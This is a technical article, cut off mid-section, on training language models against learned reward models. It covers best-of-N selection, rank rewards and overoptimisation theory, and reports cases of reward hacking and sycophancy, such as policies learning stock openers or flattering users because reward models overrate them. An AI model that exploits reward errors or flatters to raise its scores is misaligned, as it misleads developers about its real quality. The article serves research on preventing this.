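# Grouping, clustering and selecting responses instead of directly optimising a learned reward model

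## Training against a learned reward model, and what can replace it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns from those comparisons to score any response, and further training makes the language model more likely to give responses that score well. The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. Developers have used RLHF for summarisation, question answering and general-purpose assistants, where a program cannot easily judge whether a response is good.

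A reward model's score is an imperfect estimate of human judgment, and training that maximises the score tends to exploit its errors. Several methods therefore avoid optimising the score directly. They pick the best of several responses, sort responses into groups, or merge similar scores.

### From preference pairs to a score

Training usually starts from a model, called the reference model, that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating human demonstrations. For each prompt $x$, the developer samples two responses and asks a person, or sometimes another AI model, which is better. Each comparison yields a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$.

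The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, describe it as widely practised in RLHF, and also as prone to lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. It assumes that every response has a single number attached, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their numbers:

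$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

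A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the network scores the preferred response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred response one point below.

The loss depends only on the gap between two responses' scores, so a score means nothing on its own. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The loss also has no separate category for ties. If people split evenly between two responses, the best fit is a gap of zero, but a network that outputs a continuous number will almost never give two different responses exactly the same score. Reinforcement learning will then use the remaining gap as if it reflected a real preference.

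### From the score to the policy

The next stage trains the policy to earn high scores without straying far from the reference model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, give the objective in its standard form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

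Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely give. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

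This problem has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra produce it. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all responses, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

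The objective then equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, at $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with every response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000. The ratio is the same whether the extra point reflects better quality or a mistake by the reward model.

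Developers cannot compute $\pi^*$ directly because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response, so they approximate it with reinforcement learning. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, raises the probability of those whose reward is above a baseline, and lowers the probability of the rest. It also limits how far the policy can move from its own recent version, so that no single batch of scores changes it too much.

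Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gets its baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ candidates with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each candidate receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of candidates with a positive advantage and lowers that of candidates with a negative one. Some versions do not divide by the standard deviation. The rewards may come from a reward model or from a verifier, a program that checks an answer, for instance by running unit tests on code.

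### The rise and fall of true quality

By 2022, people who trained models against a learned reward model had often seen the score keep rising after the responses stopped improving and began to get worse. Measuring this effect was expensive because it took many human judgments to establish how good the responses were at each stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by measuring the effect without human judgments.

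The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Each smaller model was a proxy for the gold model, just as the reward model in ordinary RLHF is an imperfect proxy for human judgment. The researchers then optimised a policy against the proxy, either with PPO or by drawing many candidates and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and scored the results with both models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

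The curves had a regular shape. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score, starting from zero, followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method. The coefficient $a$ governs the early gains and $b$ how quickly exploitation eats into them. Setting the derivatives to zero shows where to stop. Under best-of-N the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning the peak comes at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the gains have gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite, but the best-of-N formula passed a proper test: the researchers fitted it on up to 1,000 candidates per prompt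 and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

Bigger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models barely beat chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation against the proxy than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

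Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain a fall of this kind. If the proxy score is true quality plus such noise, and true quality is also normally distributed, then picking responses with high proxy scores selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of each apparent gain is real, so true quality still rises with every increase in the proxy score. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so either the noise is not normally distributed or the proxy has systematic errors that optimisation exploits.

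This failure is called reward hacking. The policy raises its proxy reward by exploiting the reward's errors, without improving in true quality. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF. An overfitted model scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. A policy that hacks its reward still gets high scores from the reward model on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what people wanted.

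The KL penalty gave surprisingly little protection in these experiments. A larger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done, but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and Lambert still calls the penalty the main control in practice. Both can be right, because limiting how far the model moves from its starting point is useful even if it doesn't improve the gold score at a given distance.

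All the numbers from this setup depend on a gold model that is a neural network of the same family as the proxies. Human judgment may diverge from a reward model in other ways and at other points, so the overall shape of the results generalises better than the coefficients.

### Reward hacking in 2026

The problem persists with current models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, on two tasks that no program can check: replying to a patient as a clinical counsellor, and writing short stories. They used a separate Bradley-Terry reward model for each task and outside benchmarks to estimate true quality. The reward models' scores kept rising over 200 training steps, but the benchmark scores peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 on counselling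 and from 58.9 to 54.8 on creative writing by the end of training.

The responses themselves make it harder to blame part of the decline on the benchmarks, which are also proxies. By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Retraining the reward model on the recurring faults that the researchers had found did not stop the reward hacking.

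Similar failures have reached the public. Lambert recounts how OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model flatter users to an alarming degree, and withdrew it three days later. The company's benchmarks and user tests had looked good, but a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other training signals.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. It traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour responses with one of the two words over responses to the same problem without them. The habit also grew in responses written without the prompt for that personality. OpenAI found many responses with these words in its data for supervised fine-tuning,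 in which a model learns by imitating chosen responses. It described a loop in which rewarded responses become training examples and strengthen the habit. This matters for the methods to come because fine-tuning on selected responses can carry a reward's quirks into a model without any reinforcement learning at that step.

Better reward models have not solved the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found that biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence remained despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases towards the styles of particular models. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, report that leading defences against reward hacking perform poorly when the data differ from the reward model's training data. A policy under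 strong optimisation is likely to produce such data.

### Eight answers about Wimbledon

A small example shows how a reward model's errors reach the policy. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two publicly available reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM, to score eight answers to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the answers are correct, since the tournament had singles and doubles champions. The last column of the table gives the result of applying the GRPO formula to the seven Skywork V1 scores shown.

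| Answer | Wimbledon 2019 | ArmoRM score | Skywork V1 score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simona Halep | won women's singles | 0.074 | | |
| Novak Djokovic | won men's singles | 0.084 | −1.3 | +1.39 |
| Barbora Strýcová | won women's doubles | 0.048 | −1.7 | +1.34 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | won women's doubles | 0.042 | −8.2 | +0.52 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | won men's doubles | 0.031 | −15.4 | −0.38 |
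| Robert Farah | won men's doubles | 0.032 | −19.3 | −0.87 |
| Jack Sock | did not win | 0.035 | −18.8 | −0.81 |
| Martina Hingis | did not win | 0.031 | −21.9 | −1.20 |

Djokovic and Farah are equally correct answers, but Skywork V1 scores them 18 points apart. It even scores Farah below Sock, who won nothing that year. ArmoRM uses a quite different scale but makes a similar mistake, scoring Sock above both Farah and Cabal.

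Viswanathan and colleagues argue that people's preferences among such answers should be equal on average, and that differences reflect personal context or bias in the ratings. Djokovic could be considered the better answer because more readers know his name, but fame explains little of the 6.5-point gap between Skywork V1's scores for Hsieh and Strýcová, who won the same title as partners.

GRPO training on these seven answers as a group would make Cabal and Farah less likely, although both are correct. A verifier that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one would produce an advantage of +0.63 for each of the five champions and −1.58 for Sock and Hingis. The formula for the optimal policy gives more extreme results. If the reference model gave all seven answers equally often and $\beta$ were 1, the optimal policy would name Djokovic about 66 million times as often as Farah, and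 Sock about 1.6 times as often as Farah. Real training moves the policy towards that optimum but stops well short of it.

For this prompt the damage would be slight, because a policy that always answered "Djokovic" would always be right. The damage is greater when two equally good responses differ in a habit that the policy can learn and repeat on other prompts, such as opening with "Okay". Viswanathan and colleagues call the underlying fault oversensitivity.

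### Five ways to use the candidates differently

Each of the following methods starts, like GRPO, from several candidates for the same prompt.

- In best-of-N sampling, the developer leaves the policy as it is, draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score.
- In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer keeps the best candidates, or the ones a verifier has passed, and fine-tunes the model to imitate them.
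- Group-wise preference optimisation trains the policy to make a set of preferred candidates more probable relative to a set of rejected ones.
- Reward clustering merges scores that are probably equivalent into a single level and runs reinforcement learning on the levels.
- Rewarding agreement means grouping candidates that give the same answer and favouring the answer that most of them share.

Most of these methods still use a reward model and change only how its score affects the policy. Selecting answers by agreement can work without one, and so can fine-tuning on responses that a verifier has passed. The other methods keep the reward model's errors, and the choice of method determines which errors do harm. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so an 18-point lead counts the same as a half-point lead. But it also keeps every mistake in that order, so if Farah and Sock are the only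 candidates, it returns Sock, the wrong answer. Reward clustering could give both answers the same reward, which would remove the reward for preferring the wrong answer without creating one for preferring the right one.

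## Picking the best of N candidates

Best-of-N sampling draws N independent candidates from the reference model at inference time and uses the reward model only to pick the highest-scoring one. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that when people's preferences change, the developer only has to update the reward model and can avoid expensive retraining of the language model.

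The scorer can also be another language model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), an AI judge reads the question, one candidate and a rubric of weighted criteria, then scores the candidate. The judge is instructed not to reward length for its own sake. If several candidates tie for the top score, the one generated first is selected.

Picking the best of N candidates changes the distribution of responses users receive, even though no weights change. The new distribution is also a policy, so it has a win rate and a KL divergence from the reference model, both easy to calculate.

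### The distribution of the winner

Suppose that no two candidates ever have the same score. Let $F(r(y))$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score lower than $y$. For $y$ to win, one of the N draws must be $y$ and the other $N-1$ must all score lower. The winning draw can come in any of N positions, so

$$\pi_N(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\cdot N\cdot F(r(y))^{N-1}$$

With N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile of the scores becomes 2.9 times as likely as before, a median response half as likely, and one at the 10th percentile 1/250 as likely. For any N, the highest-scoring response becomes at most N times as likely.

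To get the win rate, let $u = F(r(y))$. For a response drawn from the reference model, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, because a tenth of responses fall in the bottom tenth, and so on. Best-of-N returns the largest of N such numbers, which has density $N u^{N-1}$. A fresh sample from the reference model scores lower with probability $u$, so the win rate is

$$\int_0^1 u\cdot N u^{N-1}\,du = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

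The same answer follows from symmetry. Among N candidates and one fresh sample, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The fresh sample beats the selected candidate only if it has the highest score of all, which happens with probability 1/(N+1).

For the KL divergence, the ratio of the two densities is $N u^{N-1}$, and the average of $\ln u$ under best-of-N is $-1/N$. Therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \ln N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

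| N | Proxy win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 512 | 99.8% | 5.24 |

These numbers are the same for every prompt, language model and reward model. A scorer that gave each response a fixed random number would also produce an 80% win rate at N = 4 if it also judged the comparison. The proxy win rate therefore reflects only the number of candidates, and only an independent judge can show whether the responses improved.

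The divergence grows slowly with N. When Gao and colleagues extended their best-of-N experiments from 1,000 candidates to 60,000, the divergence given by the formula rose only from 5.9 to 10.0.

Best-of-N also achieves a high proxy win rate for its divergence. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* shows that its trade-off between the two is essentially the best possible. For example, best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.64 and wins 80.0% of the time. The best policy with the same divergence has a density proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, with $\lambda$ about 4.9, and wins 80.4% of the time.

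### Repeated responses and tied scores

Researchers used $\ln N - (N-1)/N$ for years as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation above treats every draw as a new response with its own score, but a language model can produce the same response twice. If $F_{\le}(y)$ is the share of reference responses that score no higher than $y$, and $F_{<}(y)$ the share that score strictly lower, the exact distribution is

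$$\pi_N(y) = F_{\le}(y)^N - F_{<}(y)^N$$

This is the chance that all N draws score no higher than $y$, minus the chance that they all score lower.

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has only two possible outputs, equally likely, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the better output with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$. At N = 4 the true divergence is 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64. As N increases, the true divergence approaches $\ln 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The win rate levels off at 75%, because half of the fresh samples are also the better output and count as ties, each worth half a win.

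The true divergence can never exceed the value given by the formula. To see why, we can arrange the responses along a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, giving each an interval as wide as its probability. Sampling a response then means picking a random point on the line, and best-of-N picks the highest of N points. The formula gives the exact KL divergence between the distribution of that highest point and the distribution of a single random point. The user sees only which interval the point falls in, and discarding information can't increase a KL divergence. If different responses tie and chance decides between them, they share an interval, and the same argument applies.

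How much this matters depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For 64 candidates and a $\delta$ of one in a million, the error is below 0.01. Prompts that call for long answers easily meet that condition, unlike those with short factual answers. In tests with Gemma 9B IT, Google's open-weight model, the formula was already loose at about 20 candidates on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

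Coarse scores have the same effect even if the responses are long and varied. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the reward for code is often the share of test cases passed, so many programs tie and formulas for continuous scores are only approximations. Ties are most extreme with a verifier that gives only 0 or 1. If a share $p$ of reference responses pass, best-of-N returns a passing one with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, and the divergence cannot exceed $\ln(1/p)$.

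The correction favours best-of-N. Many published comparisons, including Gao and colleagues', used the formula to plot best-of-N against reinforcement learning, so they may have overstated how far best-of-N moved from the reference model, but they can't have understated it.

### A reward made of ranks

Best-of-N looks quite unlike reinforcement learning, but its distribution is the exact solution of the same KL-regularised objective with a different reward. The optimal policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Replace the score with $\ln F(r(y))$ and set $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, and the policy becomes

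$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(N-1)\ln F(r(y))} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,F(r(y))^{N-1}$$

Multiplying by N makes the probabilities sum to one and gives the best-of-N distribution. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives this result, along with a correction term for repeated responses. Choosing N therefore sets the strength of the KL penalty, with $\beta$ equal to 0.33 at N = 4 and 0.016 at N = 64.

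The reward $\ln F$ depends only on a response's rank among the reference model's responses, so the size of a lead makes no difference to best-of-N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that a reward model should likewise be judged by how it ranks responses. Earlier theory used the squared error of the scores, which depends on their scale. Sriraman and Block instead draw pairs of responses from the reference model and count how often the reward model disagrees with the true ranking, counting half a disagreement when only one of the two has a tie. They also doubt that a true numerical score exists if people only ever compare pairs. By their measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate. The choice of N matters because the highest of many imperfect scores is likely to be an overestimate,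 as Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the rank reward resists reward hacking better than ordinary RLHF because it does not depend on the size of the scores and because its logarithm penalises bad responses more than it rewards excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 to the reward, while moving from the median to the 99th adds only 0.7.

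This is plausible for small N, but the second reason weakens quickly as N grows, because $1/\beta$ multiplies every difference. At N = 4, a response at the 99th percentile is about 8 times as likely to be selected as a median one. At N = 64, it is about $5\times10^{18}$ times as likely, so only the very top of the ranking matters.

Using ranks also doesn't help if the order is wrong. Best-of-N still optimises against the reward model, and it can exploit any error that changes the ranking. Suppose a reward model scores every reply that opens with "Okay" above every reply that doesn't, and the reference model opens 5% of its replies that way. Best-of-4 raises that share to 19%, best-of-16 to 56% and best-of-64 to 96%.

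### Selecting among the Wimbledon answers

The eight answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" show both the gains and the errors. Viswanathan and colleagues report ArmoRM scores for all eight, so the exact formula gives the probability of each answer. For the table, we assume that the reference model gives all eight equally often, and we break the tie between Cabal and Hingis at random.

| Answer | ArmoRM score | One sample | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
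|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | 0.084 | 12.5% | 41.4% | 88.2% |
| Simona Halep | 0.074 | 12.5% | 27.0% | 10.8% |
| Barbora Strýcová | 0.048 | 12.5% | 16.4% | 0.9% |
| Hsieh Su-wei | 0.042 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Jack Sock (wrong) | 0.035 | 12.5% | 4.3% | under 0.01% |
| Robert Farah | 0.032 | 12.5% | 1.6% | under 0.01% |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | 0.031 | 12.5% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| Martina Hingis (wrong) | 0.031 | 12.5% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

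Selection works well here by the measure most users care about, the chance of a wrong answer, which falls from 25% to 4.5% with four candidates and almost to zero with sixteen. It falls because the four highest-scoring names are all correct. The ranking is bad lower down, and best-of-4 gives Sock's name more than twice as often as the names of the two men's doubles champions combined.

Best-of-16 also favours one correct answer over the others. All six champions deserve the same reward, but it names Djokovic 88% of the time, because ArmoRM's preference for him over Halep counts as much as its preference for Halep over Sock. Using ranks doesn't reduce the oversensitivity that Viswanathan and colleagues describe, and it turns even the smallest difference between two equally good answers into a full step in the ranking.

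Ranks do remove the dependence on the reward model's scale. With $\beta = 1$ and the raw scores, the KL-regularised optimum would favour Djokovic over Hingis by only 5% under ArmoRM, but by a factor of almost 900 million under Skywork V1. A developer who switched reward models would have to retune $\beta$ completely, whereas best-of-4 needs no such adjustment.

With only eight possible answers, the KL formula soon becomes inaccurate as N grows. The true divergence is 0.62 at N = 4 and 1.68 at N = 16, close to the formula's 0.64 and 1.84. At N = 64 the true divergence is 2.08, but the formula gives 3.17. The true value can't rise further because the policy already answers "Djokovic" nearly every time.

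### Accepting a share of the samples

Instead of keeping exactly one candidate, developers might keep the best quarter of a batch or every candidate that scores above a threshold. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) puts these rules into one framework, called GRAFT. The paper studies diffusion models, which generate images and molecules, but its lemma holds for samples from any model.

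The lemma concerns rules that accept or reject each sample according to its reward, its rank in the batch and similar information. The accepted samples follow the optimal policy of a KL-regularised objective whose reward is

$$\hat r(x) = \alpha \ln P(\text{accept}\mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The proof is one application of Bayes' rule. The distribution of accepted samples is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,P(\text{accept}\mid x)$, which is the same as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{\hat r(x)/\alpha}$.

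Suppose the rule keeps the top K of M samples. A sample survives if at most $K-1$ of the others beat it, so

$$\frac{\hat r(x)}{\alpha} = \ln \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\binom{M-1}{k} F^{M-1-k}(1-F)^k$$

with $F$ short for $F(r(x))$. Setting K = 1 leaves $(M-1)\ln F$, the rank reward of best-of-M. (Anil and colleagues' text has M in place of M − 1 here, but their formula gives M − 1.) Setting K = M accepts everything and changes nothing.

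Beirami and colleagues analyse a related method they call rewind-and-repeat, which samples until a response reaches a threshold. The table compares three rules that each draw an average of four samples for every one they keep.

| Rule | Proxy win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 of 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| Best 2 of 8 | 83.3% | 0.83 |
| Repeat until a response is in the top quarter | 87.5% | 1.39 |

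The threshold rule gets the highest win rate for the computation it uses but moves furthest from the reference model. Loosening the threshold to bring its divergence down to 0.64 cuts its win rate to 73.5%, well below that of best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues also find that, in general, best-of-N is better for a given divergence and rewind-and-repeat is better for a given amount of computation. A fixed threshold also requires scores to be comparable across prompts, which Bradley-Terry training does not ensure.

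Acceptance rules can also depend on more than the score. In a molecule generation task where the reward is 1 for a stable molecule and 0 otherwise, Anil and colleagues keep only one copy of each structure in a batch. By the lemma, this is equivalent to a reward that falls as a structure becomes more common, so the selected samples stay varied. A similar rule for the Wimbledon answers, with a verifier as the scorer, would favour the champions that appear least often in the model's answers.

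### Costs and limits

Each answer requires N generations and N scorings. The candidates can be generated in parallel, so users don't have to wait N times as long, but the same hardware can serve only 1/N as many users. The returns also diminish. Going from 16 candidates to 64 quadruples the computation but raises the proxy win rate only from 94.1% to 98.5%. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, and Sessa and colleagues therefore train the model to imitate its own best-of-N output, so that a single sample is enough.

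A harder limit is that selection can only return what the reference model produces. If each candidate has probability $p$ of being good, the chance that at least one of $N$ is good is $1-(1-p)^N$. If the model finds a solution once in a thousand attempts, 64 candidates give a 6% chance of finding it, and an even chance takes about 700. In Sriraman and Block's theory, $N$ must likewise be very large if the reference model puts much less probability on good responses than the policy to be matched.

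This limit also restricts reward hacking. If the reference model opened one counselling reply in a thousand with "Okay", best-of-64 could raise that share to 6% at most. Reaching the 60% seen in Baldo and colleagues' GRPO run would take more than 900 candidates per prompt. Reinforcement learning can reach that share with small groups because it samples each new group from a policy that earlier updates have shifted.

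## How many candidates to draw before selection exploits the reward model

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that best-of-N has a good response to choose from, but also that the reward model greatly overrates one of the responses. Because best-of-N selects by score alone, it favours both good responses and overrated ones. Whether true quality keeps rising with N depends on how large the rare errors are and whether they tend to occur on low-quality responses.

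### Normally distributed errors

Suppose that each score is the sum of true quality $V$ and an error $X$, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2, so the highest of N scores averages $\sqrt{2}\,m_N$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N standard normal numbers. Since quality and error have equal variances, half of that is true quality:

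$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{winner}}] = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}\,m_N = \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{2}}$$

For 16 candidates $m_N$ is 1.77, so selection improves quality by 1.25 standard deviations.

A less accurate reward model makes the gain smaller, but the gain still rises with every extra candidate. If the model's errors have three times the standard deviation of quality, best-of-16 raises quality by only 0.56 standard deviations.

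### Rare, very large errors

Suppose the same reward model also has a fault that one response in 1,000 triggers, whatever the response's quality. The fault adds an amount to the score so large and so variable that quality no longer affects which faulty response scores highest. With probability $0.999^N$, a batch of $N$ responses contains no faulty response, and selection works as before. Otherwise a faulty response wins, and its quality is average in expectation. The expected gain is therefore $0.999^N \, m_N/\sqrt{2}$.

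| N | Gain with normal errors only | Batches with a faulty response | Gain with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.4% | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.23 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 6.2% | 1.55 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 23% | 1.55 |
| 1,024 | 2.30 | 64% | 0.82 |
| 4,096 | 2.56 | 98% | 0.04 |

The gain peaks at about 1.6 near N = 130 and then disappears. If the fault affected one response in 100, the gain would peak at just over 20 candidates. In both cases the best N is well below the number of candidates a developer would have to draw to expect one faulty response, so a small test could easily miss the fault.

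*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for the case where a developer accepts only responses that score above a threshold $t$ and raises $t$ without limit. Best-of-N with a large N behaves similarly, because the winner usually comes from about the top $1/N$ of scores.

Their result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. Suppose the error is subexponential, which means that a very large sum of two independent errors almost always comes from one huge error and one ordinary one. Suppose also that very high quality is much rarer than equally large errors, in the sense that $t^p\,P(V>t)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero for some $p>1$. If quality and error are independent, then

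$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

Picking the highest-scoring response from a very large number of candidates then does no better than picking one at random. If instead the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential, as it does for normal errors, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit as more candidates are drawn.

Whether a high score reflects quality or error depends on the tails of their distributions. A score of 10 can be split evenly between quality $v$ and error $x$, or come entirely from one of them. If both are standard normal, their joint density is proportional to $e^{-(v^2+x^2)/2}$, so the exponent is −25 for the even split and −50 for the lopsided one. The even split is far more likely, and a high score nearly always includes a good deal of quality. If both densities instead fall like $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, the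 exponents are about −4.5 and −3.2, so high scores tend to come from a single extreme component, which is the error if errors have the heavier tail.

Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. Suppose the share of responses scoring above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A policy could raise the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand and leave everything else almost unchanged. That would double the average score from 1.5 to 3.0 but hardly change the average quality, and the KL divergence would be only 0.013, about a fiftieth of best-of-4's. Best-of-N is partly protected because it makes no response more than N times as likely, so it would need about a million candidates to raise the probability that much.

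### Errors that depend on quality

Real reward models may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for text written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at a KL divergence of 13, a larger divergence than best-of-N reaches with 60,000 candidates.

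This evidence comes from only two old models, and a search cannot cover every possible sequence. But if light tails are typical, something else must explain the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward model's errors are not independent of quality.

They show with a small example that dependence alone can stop the gains. Quality is standard normal, and the reward model scores every response perfectly unless its quality is between −1 and 1. For those mediocre responses it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. Yet for a response of exactly average quality, an error large enough to give a score of 6 occurs about once in 740 times, while a quality of 6 occurs once in a billion. The highest scores therefore belong to mediocre responses, and expected quality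 levels off at 1 however strict the selection. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but responses near the upper edge of the mediocre range need smaller errors to pass, which makes the limit 1.)

Dependence between quality and error can also make selection worse than no selection. This is impossible when they are independent, because a better response then has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold as a worse one. If the faulty responses in the table above were also one point worse than average, the result at N = 4,096 would be −0.94 instead of 0.04. Padding an answer or opening with a stock phrase could have this effect if a reward model overrates it and it makes responses worse.

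### Huang and colleagues' case against best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true quality a selection method can guarantee when all we know about the reward model is its average error. They assume that each response has a true reward $r^*(y)$ between 0 and some maximum, and measure the error of the learned reward $\hat r(y)$ by its expected square on responses from the reference model:

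$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\big]$$

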